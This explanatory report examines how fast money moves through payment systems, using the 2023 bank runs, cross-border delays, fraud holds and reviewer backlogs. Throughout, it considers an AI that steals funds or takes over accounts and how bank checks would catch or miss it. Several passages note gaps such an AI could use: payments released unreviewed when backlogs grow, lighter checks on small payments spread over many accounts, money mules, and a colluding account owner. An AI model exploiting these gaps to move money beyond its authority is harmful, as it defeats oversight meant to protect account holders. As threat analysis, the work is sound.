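Suppose a bank's incoming and outgoing payments usually balance, with a typical variation of $20 million a day. If $120 million more goes out than comes in on one day, its score is −6. The economists counted a score below −5 between March 9 and 14 as a run, because fewer than 0.2% of daily scores had been that low in the previous year. They left out banks that averaged fewer than 30 Fedwire payments a day, whose scores would be unreliable, which left 663 banks. They then excluded any bank that had scored below −5 during the previous year.

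They found runs at 22 banks, only two of which failed during those days. Five banks had runs on Friday, March 10, and 19 had runs on Monday, March 13, including some that had runs on both days. At some banks, the net outflow in a single day reached 10% of the bank's total assets.

On run days, the banks sent only about 20% more payments than usual, but their total value more than tripled. At Signature, 1,600 withdrawals totaled $18.6 billion, an average of $11.6 million each. The economists found no sign of a run in ACH data, where most withdrawals by ordinary households would have appeared.

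Regulators announced SVB's closure shortly before noon Eastern on Friday. Banks that had runs that day sent about 90% of their payments by value in the afternoon, 28 percentage points more than normal. The human treasurers and fund managers who controlled large deposits therefore took only a few hours to read the news, decide what to do and get their banks to send the money.

It was much harder to predict which banks would have runs. Banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits were more likely to have them, but many banks that looked just as weak had none. Of the 22 banks, 18 had publicly traded shares, which suggests that a falling share price helped depositors act at the same time. Cipriani and colleagues add in their June 2026 revision that some of the money left the banking system, while much of the rest went to the largest banks.

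Experts still disagree about why the run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was so fast. A common explanation in 2023, quoted in Legal Dive's coverage of the Federal Reserve's review, was that social media spread the alarm and technology made withdrawals immediate. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings of an independent review of the bank's failure. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s Bowman Challenges Social Media Story Behind SVB Collapse* (2026), that review and new research cast doubt on the social media explanation. The payment records fit these doubts, since a few hundred well-connected investors could have started a run like this by telephone. But the records don't rule out a role for social media, because large depositors read it too.

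### What stopped the withdrawals

On Thursday, Fedwire closed at 4 p.m. in California, where SVB was based, and withdrawals that the bank had not sent by then had to wait. According to California's banking regulator, SVB also ended the day with a cash balance of about minus $958 million. It couldn't cover more wires because it hadn't arranged enough emergency borrowing in advance.

On Friday morning the regulator closed SVB before customers could withdraw the expected $100 billion. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, had ordered wires out of SVB on Thursday, but the bank hadn't processed them before it closed, so $3.3 billion was stuck there over the weekend. Deciding faster on Thursday would have helped Circle only if SVB had then sent the wires.

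On Sunday evening the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature. Both reopened on Monday under government control, and customers kept withdrawing. FDIC staff suggested that depositors were unsure how and when the two banks would leave government control, according to Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*. SVB's closure gave officials a weekend to act, but much of the money must have left afterwards, because the bank's net deposit loss of $89.9 billion is more than twice Thursday's outflow.

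Most of the other banks survived by borrowing. Cipriani and colleagues had weekly balance sheets for about half the banks in their sample. Between March 8 and 15, the typical bank that had a run lost deposits worth 4% of its assets and borrowed slightly more than that. Banks borrowed mostly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, and some also borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve. By the end of June, the survivors had generally regained their lost deposits but were paying noticeably higher interest.

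Closing time would do less to slow a bank run today because FedNow and RTP run around the clock, but limits on customers' payments would still slow one. With a limit of $100,000 per payment, an average Signature withdrawal would have taken 116 instant payments, and a cap on the account's daily total would have stopped most of them.

### What the runs imply for an AI

The runs show that the US payment system can carry more money in a day than an AI is ever likely to need for a purchase. The $42 billion that left SVB was about 1% of what Fedwire carried on an average day a few months earlier. Neither the number of payments nor their size strained the network.

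But the senders were thousands of customers whom the banks had already identified, and they were moving their own money. Cipriani and colleagues point out that a depositor leaving by wire must also have an account at another bank. On Friday the money went mainly to the very largest banks, which suggests that the first to leave were institutions that already had accounts there.

To steal $42 billion from SVB, an AI would have needed control of thousands of customers' accounts, and receiving accounts that could take in huge sums without attracting attention. The customers would have complained, whereas in March 2023 they ordered the transfers themselves. The fraud checks were also screening genuine customer payments then, even if the amounts were unusual. The runs are therefore weak evidence of how much a thief could move. The 2025 theft through Pix, in which criminals took hundreds of millions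 of reais overnight, is better evidence.

The runs are much better evidence of how fast an AI inside an established company could move money. The average withdrawal from Signature was enough to buy the $5 million room of servers twice, and it took a single order. An AI with authority over a company's treasury could send a payment that large on an ordinary day, as quickly as a human treasurer could, if it was within the AI's spending limit.

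Faster thinking would save some time in a case like SVB's. The bank made its announcement on Wednesday after the stock market had closed, and the large outflow came on Thursday. An AI treasurer could have read the announcement within seconds, sent its order that evening, and been near the front of the line on Thursday morning, while many human treasurers were still talking to their colleagues. A lead of a few hours matters mainly in a run, when it can decide who gets their money out in time.

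### AI agents and idle deposits

AI agents might also move money for millions of ordinary customers to earn them more interest. *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (PYMNTS, 2026) discusses the interest-free deposits at three big US banks, which would be an obvious target. Moving all $1.6 trillion would take almost a year and a half at FedNow's recent pace of about $3 billion a day. Fedwire carries more than $1.6 trillion in a day, but it is built for large payments, and banks usually charge customers for each wire.

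In the Bloomberg column *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, Mukherjee (2026) argues that agents threaten banks more than stablecoins do. US banks hold about $19 trillion in deposits, and the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that agents could cost banks worldwide $65 billion of the interest income they earn on deposits. Mukherjee expects an agent to move an idle dollar in milliseconds whenever another bank pays slightly more.

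Today's payments can't move that fast. Even an instant payment takes seconds, and a customer without an account at the better-paying bank must open one first. Several large US banks also refuse to let outside agents move money. Mukherjee suggests that agents may prefer cheap public networks such as Pix and UPI, but those have their own controls. UPI normally requires the customer to enter a PIN for each payment. In a trial of purchases through ChatGPT that began in October 2025, customers instead set aside a sum in advance for the agent to spend.

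Mukherjee also expects companies to let agents in their treasury software choose where to keep their cash. These agents seem more likely than household agents to move large sums quickly, because companies hold bigger balances, often already have accounts at several banks, and made most of the withdrawals in the 2023 bank runs.

Household money could still become less stable. Insured savers left their deposits in place in March 2023 because they had little to fear and moving the money would have been a nuisance. An AI agent would spare them that effort, and it could move their money to get a better rate even when nobody feared a bank failure. The behavior of insured depositors in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of how deposits would behave if software managed the accounts.

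It wouldn't take an enormous shift to cause trouble. At the end of 2022, the average bank that went on to avoid a run had cash worth 6.6% of its assets and deposits worth about 82%, so its cash covered about 8% of its deposits:

6.6 ÷ 81.7 ≈ 8%

If agents moved 10% of the deposits out of a bank with $10 billion in deposits and $800 million in cash on a Saturday, the bank would have to send $1 billion and would be $200 million short. Other banks could lend it the difference over FedNow, but transfers between banks are limited to $10 million each, so it would need at least 20 transfers and a lender willing to act on a weekend. Otherwise it would have to lower its customers' transfer limits until Monday.

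This would require many agents to act on the same day. Differences in interest rates usually widen slowly, and customers' agents would probably respond at different times. The herd behavior that worries the Bundesbank would be more likely if a few companies supplied most of the agents. Mukherjee thinks banks will need compliance systems fast enough to stop a suspicious agent's payment before it clears. Those systems would also have to distinguish a faulty or hijacked agent from thousands of agents correctly doing what their owners asked.

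## Why payments between countries still take hours or days

No central bank holds accounts for all the world's banks, so most payments abroad can't settle the way Fedwire and FedNow payments do inside the United States. They usually go through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and pass on their payments.

### A payment from Ohio to Hanoi

Suppose the Ohio company owes $50,000 to a supplier in Hanoi, which wants Vietnamese dong. The company's bank and the supplier's bank have no accounts with each other, so the payment goes through two correspondents, one in New York and one in Singapore:

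1. The Ohio bank takes $50,000 from the company's account and sends it to the New York bank over Fedwire.
2. The New York bank adds $50,000 to the dollar account that the Singapore bank keeps with it.
3. The Singapore bank adds $50,000 to the dollar account that the supplier's bank keeps in Singapore.
4. The supplier's bank converts the dollars to dong and credits the supplier.

Swift's network carries payment instructions between countries in seconds, but each bank that handles a payment screens it and can hold it. Swift data in Silicon Canals' *Swift’s Cross-border Payments Processing Speed Surpasses G20 Target* show that 84% of payments go directly or through a single intermediary.

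In winter Hanoi is 12 hours ahead of Ohio. If the company sends the payment on a Friday afternoon and several things go wrong, it might go like this:

| Time in Ohio | Time in Hanoi | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 3 p.m. | Saturday, 3 a.m. | The company sends the payment |
| Friday, 3:20 p.m. | Saturday, 3:20 a.m. | Software in Singapore finds that the supplier's name resembles one on a sanctions list. The order lacks a full address, so an employee has to check |
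| Friday, 5:20 p.m. | Saturday, 5:20 a.m. | The employee clears the payment. It reaches the supplier's bank, which handles foreign payments only on weekdays |
| Sunday, 8 p.m. | Monday, 8 a.m. | The supplier's bank opens. The order doesn't state what the payment is for, so staff ask the Ohio bank |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Monday, 9 p.m. | The Ohio bank opens and answers, but the supplier's bank has closed |
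| Monday, 8 p.m. | Tuesday, 8 a.m. | The supplier's bank reads the answer and asks the supplier for an invoice |
| Monday, 11 p.m. | Tuesday, 11 a.m. | The bank converts the dollars and credits the supplier |

The payment reaches the supplier's bank after 2 hours and 20 minutes but takes 80 hours in total. The bank asks for the payment's purpose and the invoice because many countries have capital controls, which limit how much money may enter or leave and for what purposes. Currency exchange can add more delay if the bank converts money only while the local market is open.

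Better preparation would have avoided most of the delay. If the company had sent the payment at 3 p.m. on Thursday with the full address and purpose, and the supplier had already given its bank the invoice, the money would have arrived before the bank opened on Friday. The bank could then have credited the supplier by 9 a.m. local time, six hours after the company sent the payment. A careful clerk could do this too, but an AI could more easily learn the paperwork requirements and bank holidays of a hundred countries.

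### Closing hours

*Enhancing cross-border payments step by step* (Lammer, Leppanen and Semorile, 2026) describes a survey of 82 large-value payment systems like Fedwire. On average, these systems are open for 73 of the week's 168 hours, and 11 never close. The hours when most are open are 06:00 to 11:00 UTC on weekdays, which is 1 a.m. to 6 a.m. in Ohio in winter.

Lammer and colleagues describe a Bank of England model that estimates how much payments are delayed because countries' payment systems are open at different times. Opening Britain's system five hours earlier each morning would cut the delay by about 6% and raise the share of payments that settle within an hour from 50% to 60%. Keeping it open 24 hours a day would cut the delay by about 60% and raise the share to 75%. The remaining quarter would take longer than an hour, presumably because systems in other countries would still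 close for part of the day.

Britain's system is due to start opening at 1:30 a.m. instead of 6 a.m. in September 2027. The Bank of England has also asked for views on adding a weekend day, which would start in 2029 at the earliest.

### The G20 targets

In 2021 the G20, a group of large economies, set a target that by the end of 2027 at least 75% of international payments should reach the recipient within an hour of the order, and the rest within one business day. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and regions, measures progress. It classes payments of $100,000 or more as wholesale and smaller ones as retail, and tracks remittances, the money migrants send home, separately.

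According to the FSB's *Annual Progress Report on Meeting the Targets for Cross-border Payments* (2024), 50.6% of wholesale payments over Swift reached the customer within an hour and 92% within one business day. Both shares were slightly lower than in 2023. The FSB attributes part of the drop to Swift changing which days it left out of the count and to some banks needing extra time to translate messages in a new format.

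The FSB's *G20 Roadmap for Enhancing Cross-border Payments* (2025) reports a slight improvement and concludes that the world is unlikely to make satisfactory progress by 2027. The FSB published the 2026 figures on November 16, and this section takes them from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *海外送金の費用、3年でほぼ変わらず FSBがG20目標の2026年進捗報告* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale payments, within an hour | 53.8% | 50.6% | Over 50% | 57% |
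| Wholesale payments, within one business day | 92.7% | 92% | Over 90% | 93.9% |
| Retail services, within an hour | 34.2% | 33.5% | 35.4% | 32.9% |
| Retail services, within one business day | 74% | 69% | 67.3% | 59.8% |
| Remittance services, within an hour | 52.6% | 53.1% | 54.4% | 60% |

Wholesale payments have gained 3.2 percentage points in three years and need another 18 to meet the one-hour target.

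The retail figures are less reliable. They show the share of services that promise a given speed, based on the times providers quote before a payment starts, and the sample of providers changes from year to year. Still, businesses evidently can't count on fast payments, since in 2025 only 2.2% of business-to-business services promised delivery within an hour, and 39.6% within one business day.

### Reaching the bank and reaching the customer

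The G20's target is for 75% of payments to reach the customer's account within an hour. Swift (2024) reported a figure of 90% for its network, but this counts payments that reached the destination bank within an hour. Finextra, covering the same data, reports that only 43% reached the customer's account in that time.

The FSB gets its wholesale figures from Swift, so the two don't really disagree. Swift separates the time a payment takes to reach the recipient's bank (in-flight time) from the time that bank takes to credit the customer (the beneficiary leg). The Middle East had one of the largest gaps between the two in 2024. 87.5% of wholesale payments there reached the recipient's bank within an hour, but banks credited only 35.3% to the customer within an hour of receiving them.

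The trip between banks has since become very fast. *Spotlight on Speed* (2026), a Swift press release from November, reports that half of payments reach the recipient's bank within 40 seconds and 75% within 10 minutes. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Bankenschelte von Swift* (2026), the customer still waits about an hour in a third of the markets Swift studied, and the final stage takes 80% of the total time on average. Making the trip between banks instantaneous would therefore cut the total time by only about 20%.

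Swift's *Spotlight on Speed 2025* (2025) ranks the causes of delay at the final stage:

1. Reporting rules, especially those that make banks record the purpose of a payment for national statistics
2. Currency controls and other national risk controls
3. A lack of systems that run around the clock
4. Manual work, including checks for financial crime

Swift has a reason to emphasize delays outside its own network, but the FSB also finds that the final stage has traditionally been the slowest. Financial crime checks probably rank last because most payments are routine. The checks would matter more for a new customer receiving $5 million from abroad.

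Some of the reporting delay should shrink as banks adopt ISO 20022, a message format with separate fields for details such as addresses and payment purposes. Swift's network switched to it for international payments in November 2025. But rules on where companies store data are getting stricter. The FSB's survey found 39 countries and regions that require companies to store certain data locally, up from 23 a year earlier, although more countries and regions answered the question this time. Eight said they had no legal way to send such data abroad, which could make it harder for a bank there to answer a foreign bank's questions.

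### Slow countries behind the averages

The global figure of 57% covers wide regional differences. In 2026, 74.2% of wholesale payments to North America reached the customer within an hour, compared with 28.8% in Asia-Pacific and 26% in Africa. Speed also depends on the type of payment. In 2024 sub-Saharan Africa had the slowest final stage for wholesale payments but the largest share of remittance services that delivered within an hour, at 62%. Many families there collect remittances in cash. It could therefore be easier for an AI to send someone in the region $200 for a small job than to pay a company there $200,000.

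Even a good global figure can hide long waits. Suppose that out of 100 payments, 57 take 10 minutes, 37 take six hours and six take four days. The typical payment arrives within 10 minutes, but the average is

(57 × 0.17 + 37 × 6 + 6 × 96) ÷ 100 ≈ 8 hours

and the six slowest payments account for about 70% of all the waiting. These times are invented, but the shares are close to the FSB's for 2026. Measuring in business days hides more of the wait, because Swift excludes non-business days from its timing. A payment sent on Friday afternoon that arrives on Monday morning can count as taking less than one business day, although the recipient waited almost three days.

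### Links between instant payment systems

Some countries are trying to avoid correspondent banks for small payments by connecting their instant payment systems. Singapore and Thailand made the first such link in 2021. A customer in Singapore could send money to a Thai mobile number within minutes, but only up to S$1,000 a day (about $750 at the time).

Connecting each pair of countries' payment systems separately soon becomes impractical, because five countries need 10 links and 20 countries need 190. Nexus, a project that began at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, would let each system connect once and reach all the others. The central banks of India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand have formed a company to run Nexus and plan to open it in 2027. According to 日本時事新聞, the number of instant payment systems planning new foreign links doubled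 in a year.

Australia has worked on the last step instead. Since 2023, banks there have been able to use the country's instant payment system to complete payments from abroad at any hour. Many of these payments still arrive during business hours because of when people send them.

These links reduce delays from closing hours and intermediaries, but banks must still check for sanctions and fraud, and capital controls that require an invoice still apply. Faster links may also make fraud easier, which is why Malaysia is arranging to share data with partner countries. The Atlantic Council's *Faster, cheaper, safer?* (2026) warns that pursuing one of the G20's goals may undermine another. Officials could respond by keeping payment limits low. Linked systems would then help an AI pay workers abroad much more than they would help it buy machines.

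### Tokenized deposits

Tokenized deposits, which are bank deposits recorded as tokens on a shared ledger, could speed up larger payments. Citi has used them to move clients' money between its branches in several countries at any hour. This is fairly simple for a single bank because it owes the money at both ends.

If the payer and the recipient use different banks, one bank has to pay the other, usually in central bank money. PYMNTS's *Jackson Hole and G20 Map a Future of 24/7 Payments and AI* (2026) notes that tokenized markets still need money for settlement outside normal hours. Until more central banks settle payments at those times, the banks must extend each other credit overnight or set money aside in advance.

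Currency exchange raises a similar problem because the two currencies settle in different systems. The Bank of England and the central banks of Singapore and Thailand say they have found a way to streamline foreign exchange transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK Tests Cross-Border Settlement With Singapore and Thailand* (2026). They have only tested it, so companies can't yet rely on it for payments.

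### Choosing a faster route

A payer can often reduce these delays by choosing where to send the money. Finextra reports that the countries where payments arrive fastest have banks that process payments around the clock and no significant currency or capital controls on incoming payments. If sellers in the United States and Vietnam offer the same $5 million of servers, a buyer with money in a US bank can avoid a cross-border payment by choosing the American seller and paying by Fedwire.

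An international company has more options. If the Ohio company had a subsidiary in Hanoi with enough dong in a local account, the subsidiary could pay the supplier by domestic transfer, and the Ohio company could replace the money later, when a few days' delay wouldn't matter. An AI running such a company's treasury could do this routinely. A newcomer would first have to pass identity checks and open an account in each country, which could take longer than the original payment. Companies that promote stablecoins offer a way around the banks, as PYMNTS's *The G20 Is Coming for Stablecoins’ Best Cross-Border Sales Pitch* (2026) describes.

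A payer can't choose a bank route without any screening, and a roundabout route usually involves more of it. If each bank stopped 2% of payments for review, independently of the others, a payment through one bank would have a 2% chance of a delay. Through four banks the chance would be

1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 8%

An indirect route may also look suspicious in itself, because money launderers use such routes to hide where money came from.

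But borders slow investigators too. Participants in a 2025 FSB workshop on payment fraud said countries lacked common approaches and adequate ways to recover money, and that legal uncertainty made it hard to share information. So a bank in Singapore may not know that a bank in Ohio has just begun to suspect the same customer. Time zones and holidays can also delay a warning, as they did when thieves stole from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016.

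## Holds, limits and reviews on outgoing payments

Software approves most payments in under a second. It holds a few for an employee to review, and those can wait for hours or days. How much this would slow an AI depends on which payments the software holds and what happens to a held payment that nobody reviews in time.

### Six checks before release

When the Ohio company orders its $50,000 payment to Texas, its bank first checks the clerk's identity, usually with a password and a code sent to a phone. Some banks instead use passkeys, secret keys stored on the customer's device that a fake website can't collect. In Axios' *AI's threat to your money*, a co-founder of the payments company Yuno argues that banks should require passkeys and add a second check for large payments.

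The bank then applies velocity limits, which cap how much or how often an account may pay out in a given period. If the company may send $200,000 a day and has already sent $170,000, the software blocks any payment of more than $30,000 for the rest of that day.

A program then scores the payment for fraud risk by comparing it with the customer's habits and with past frauds. A new recipient, an unfamiliar computer or an unusually large amount raises the score. Mastercard said in 2024 that its latest scoring system for card payments took less than 50 milliseconds. The payment goes through unless the score is high, in which case the bank stops it or asks for more proof.

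In many countries the bank also checks whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. Large British banks have done this since 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to since October 2025. The United States has no nationwide equivalent. A mismatch produces a warning, which the customer can usually ignore. The check protects people who are mistaken about whom they are paying, so it would do little to stop an AI that chose the receiving account itself.

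Most apparent matches in sanctions screening turn out to be other people with similar names, but an employee has to confirm that. If the match is real, a US bank must freeze or reject the payment, depending on the sanctions, and report it to the Treasury within ten business days.

Finally, staff review whatever the software has stopped. They read the account's history and may phone the customer or ask for an invoice.

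| Check | Usual time | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Seconds, mostly spent entering a code | The result |
| Velocity limit | Milliseconds | Usually that the payment is over the limit |
| Fraud score | Milliseconds | Nothing, unless the bank asks for confirmation or stops the payment |
| Recipient name check | About a second | Whether the name matches |
| Sanctions screening | Milliseconds, or hours to days if a name is similar | Often only that there is a delay |
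| Staff review | Minutes to days | Usually the reason, if the bank suspects that someone is defrauding the customer; nothing, if it suspects money laundering |

Fraud software would give low risk scores to routine payments by an AI that runs the company's treasury. An AI that had broken into the same account would probably send a large sum to a new recipient, which is the pattern the software looks for.

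### Why most alerts are false

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate screen mostly flags honest customers. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1 in 10,000 is fraudulent. Its software catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine payments.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |

The share of alerts that are real frauds is

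800 ÷ (800 + 49,995) ≈ 1.6%

or about one in 63. The bank could make the software less sensitive. If it then wrongly flagged only 0.05% of genuine payments but caught 60% of frauds, staff would have about 5,600 alerts instead of 50,800. But 400 frauds would get through instead of 200.

An alert is much more likely to be correct when fraud is more common. Suppose 10,000 of the payments come from accounts opened in the past week, and 1 in 100 of these is fraudulent. The original screen would flag 80 frauds and about 50 genuine payments, so 62% of the alerts would be correct. Banks therefore have a statistical reason to treat new customers more strictly.

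Real-world data on the accuracy of fraud checks is patchy. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reported that its members stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorized fraud in 2024 and failed to stop £722 million, which means they caught about 67% by value. Victims lost about £450 million more in payments that fraudsters tricked them into making, which are harder to detect.

Banks publish much less about false alarms. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects them to record how long they delay each payment and whether it eventually goes through, according to its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). Some firms asked the regulator to collect figures on false alarms too, but it put off designing a permanent reporting system.

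The evidence on money laundering checks is better. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the authorities about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. The institute wanted to show that the system was wasteful, and a report that nobody follows up may still describe a crime. Even so, an alert about an AI's suspicious payment would have been among many alerts about innocent ones.

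### How long British banks can hold a payment

British banks that suspect fraud by a third party can delay a payment by up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline, which is the end of the next business day. DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024) dates this power to October 30, 2024. A bank can therefore hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order. For a payment ordered on a Thursday, that is the end of the following Wednesday.

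The bank must find its grounds for suspicion by the end of the first business day. The Financial Conduct Authority wants "more than mere speculation", and an unusual payment isn't enough in itself. The bank must also tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it, unless it comes to suspect the payer or the law forbids telling them. It may use the time only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to send the payment, and it must send it as soon as it concludes that it should.

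Parliament designed this power to protect customers from being deceived, so it isn't well suited to payments made by an AI. It covers sterling payments within the UK that the account holder authorized. A bank can't use the power when it thinks the account holder is the criminal. Larger companies can also agree with their banks to opt out, so one with an AI in charge of its payments might never face the four-day delay.

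Firms told the regulator that if a bank refuses a payment, a customer who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another bank. They also said that banks had no legal framework or shared platform for exchanging information about delayed payments in real time.

If a bank suspects that the money itself comes from crime, a stricter procedure applies. The bank must report its suspicion and wait for consent before it moves the money. The Home Office's *Circular 008/2018* (2018), from the UK interior ministry, describes the timetable:

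1. The National Crime Agency (NCA) has seven working days to answer, starting on the first working day after the report.
2. If it refuses, the bank must hold the money for 31 days while investigators look into it.
3. A court can extend this by up to 31 days at a time, to a maximum of 186 extra days.

The longest hold after a refusal is therefore 217 days, or about seven months. Telling the customer about the report can be a crime, called tipping off, but the bank may tell them once investigators have applied for an extension. An AI whose payment had stopped would get no explanation, but it might guess the reason from that.

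Few cases last that long. The NCA took an average of 2.8 days to decide in the year to March 2025, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). If it doesn't answer within seven working days, the law treats the bank as having consent, according to the law firm TLT (2025). In 2021–22 the agency refused just over 2,000 of about 83,000 requests, or 2.4%, and later granted many of the ones it had refused (Financial Institutions News, 2023).

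The cases the authorities do pursue tend to involve large sums. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) counts 57,666 requests that year. These requests helped the authorities keep £382.6 million from suspected criminals through 2,048 freezing orders, forfeitures and similar measures, an average of about £187,000 per measure. Investigators also doubled their use of court extensions, to 151, according to the payments news site The Paypers.

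Crypto exchanges seldom ask for consent. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* list 14,153 reports from exchanges that year and 107 requests for consent, which is under 1% of the reports. The proportion for fully licensed banks was about 5%. One possible reason is that the coins had often left the exchange by the time it became suspicious.

### Reports and deposit holds in the United States

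A US bank that suspects a crime files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. It normally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must not tell the customer about the report. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in its 2023 fiscal year.

Filing a report doesn't stop the payment, which may have settled weeks earlier. The bank decides whether to send the money. Under the state laws that govern wires, a bank generally doesn't have to accept a customer's order unless it has agreed to, so it can refuse a suspicious one or ask questions first. There is no national limit, like Britain's, on how long it may take to decide.

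Federal law limits how long a bank can hold a customer's deposit, which matters for an AI waiting to spend what it has received. The eCFR's *§ 229.13 Exceptions* allows longer holds for accounts less than 30 days old and for large checks. Suppose a company deposits a $50,000 cashier's check, which a bank has issued and guaranteed, into a two-week-old account. The bank must release the first $6,725 on the usual timetable, normally the next business day, but can hold the other $43,275 until the ninth business day. The regulation sets no deadline for an ordinary company check deposited in the same account. In an older account, a bank can generally hold any amount above $6,725 from a day's check deposits for about five extra business days, and must notify the customer in writing.

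None of these exceptions covers electronic payments, as America's Credit Unions' *An Overview of the Reasonable Cause to Doubt Collectibility Exception* notes. Even in a new account, the bank must make wired money available by the next business day, so an AI paid by wire would get its money much sooner than one paid by check.

*Proposed House Bill Aims to Expand Holds for Suspected Fraudulent Checks* (Gorshein, Nionakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that would let banks hold incoming wires as well as checks when they reasonably suspect fraud. The bill sets no maximum for these holds and leaves their length to regulators. It would also allow holds of up to 60 days on accounts that regulators' rules class as a greater fraud risk. A bank would need objective signs of fraud in the particular transfer and couldn't hold wires just because they came from a certain class of customer, so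 a blanket hold on wires from AI agents would probably not be allowed.

In a September 2025 letter, the Illinois community bankers' association asked regulators to give banks broad power to extend holds and freeze accounts when they suspect fraud (Schroeder, 2025). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 51 to 0, according to the community bankers' group ICBA (2026), and sent it to the full House on September 1, 2026.

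### Cooling-off periods in Singapore and India

Singapore has gone further, with a rule that can delay or block payments without an employee's suspicion. Since October 15, 2025, its major retail banks have applied the rule to current and savings accounts with at least S$50,000 (about $39,000), according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). If a payment would bring the total sent through digital banking within 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank rejects it or holds it for 24 hours. It does the same with every later payment, apart from exempt ones such as regular bills.

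Suppose an account holds S$1 million and someone sends S$300,000 in the morning, which goes through. Another S$250,000 in the afternoon would bring the total to 55% of the original balance, so the bank stops it. The rule gives the owner a day to notice the first loss before the rest of the money goes.

The bank tells the customer about a held payment at once and releases it after 24 hours unless the customer cancels it. A customer in a hurry can verify the payment with the bank, for example at a branch or by phone. An AI can't visit a branch, but some AI agents have already phoned US banks' call centers. Customers can't opt out of the holds, according to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*.

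Some people have complained that the rule delays genuine transfers, including transfers to their own accounts elsewhere. In a reply published by Mondo Visione (2025), the authorities defended it as an extra safeguard against large losses. The major banks' security measures prevented S$78 million of scam losses in the first seven months of 2025, but the rule began after that, so the figure doesn't measure the rule's effect.

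India is still deciding on its rules. Besides the one-hour delay, its central bank proposed a "kill switch" in April that would let customers halt their digital payments (Business Today, 2026). A new draft in November would let account holders choose a trusted person to approve transfers within an hour, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). The rules would take effect in 2027 and also make banks pay for losses caused by their own negligence. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) supports giving customers more control but argues that banks must remain responsible for preventing fraud and compensating victims.

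A trusted person would be a serious obstacle to an AI that had taken over someone's account, because the AI would have to deceive or control two people. This safeguard would fail if the account's real owner were helping the AI and had chosen the trusted person.

### Queues and release by default

A bank needs enough reviewers to handle the alerts it expects. If the 10 million payments in the earlier example arrive over 20 working days, they generate 2,540 alerts a day. A reviewer who works seven hours a day and spends 15 minutes on each alert can handle 28 a day, so the bank needs 91 reviewers.

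Now suppose alerts rise by 20%, because of a wave of fraud or because thousands of AI agents have begun making payments that the software flags as unusual. The same staff fall behind by about 500 cases a day. After ten working days they have a backlog of 5,000, and each new case waits about two days before anyone opens it.

If the bank holds every flagged payment until someone has reviewed it, the backlog slows the AI along with everyone else. If the bank releases payments that it hasn't reviewed by some deadline, the backlog helps the AI, because more payments go through without anyone looking at them. The rules differ a great deal on this:

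| Rule | Longest wait | What happens when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| UK fraud delay | End of the fourth business day | The bank must pay or refuse |
| UK consent request, no answer | Seven working days | The bank may pay |
| UK consent request, refused | 31 days, or 217 with court extensions | The bank may pay, unless another order freezes the money |
| Singapore's 24-hour hold | 24 hours | The payment goes through |
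| India's delay, as proposed in April | One hour | The payment goes through unless the payer cancels |
| US suspicious activity report | None | The report never held the payment |

Britain's consent system has already faced a surge in requests, from fewer than 35,000 in 2018–19 to more than 83,000 three years later, according to the compliance consultancy Comsure (2025). A UK Government (2023) assessment found that many requests gave investigators nothing to seize, while customers waited up to seven working days. In January 2023 the government responded by raising the threshold below which a bank can act without consent, from £250 to £1,000. Requests fell by 23% to 57,081 in the year to March 2024, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025). The threshold rose again to £3,000 (about $4,000) on July 31, 2025, according to the accountancy body ICAEW.

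Exempting small payments was probably sensible, because it let investigators concentrate on larger sums. But small payments now get lighter checks, which would help an AI that could spread its money over many accounts. More exemptions seem likely, because the number of payments is growing much faster than their value, and no bank could hire reviewers fast enough to keep up. According to the Reserve Bank of India, the number of digital payments in India has grown 38-fold in a decade, while their total value has little more than tripled.

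Banks can also use AI to clear the backlog. A model that read each customer's history and dismissed the obvious false alarms might cut 15 minutes of human work to two. The remaining delays would come from things software can't speed up, such as a customer not answering the phone. If the customer's AI agent answered instead, the review might take seconds, but the bank would be relying on confirmation from the same software that made the payment.

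The view that expects institutions to set the pace best fits large payments from new or stolen accounts, which software is likely to flag and hold for a reviewer. The opposite view better fits routine payments, which pass in seconds, and flagged payments that are approved by default when time runs out. A hold of a few days is also much riskier for an AI that stole $5 million than for one that earned it, because the victim of the theft may call the bank in the meantime.

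## Spreading money over many accounts

Velocity limits apply to each account separately, so someone with a thousand accounts could in principle send a thousand times as much. The argument that money would not slow an AI down depends on it being able to use many accounts in parallel. Software can create thousands of crypto wallets, but each bank account needs a person or company that has passed identity checks. Criminals get around this with money mules, people who receive money in their own accounts and pass it on for someone else. The mule networks that police and banks have found give a rough idea of how many accounts it takes to move a large sum.

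### Who the mules are

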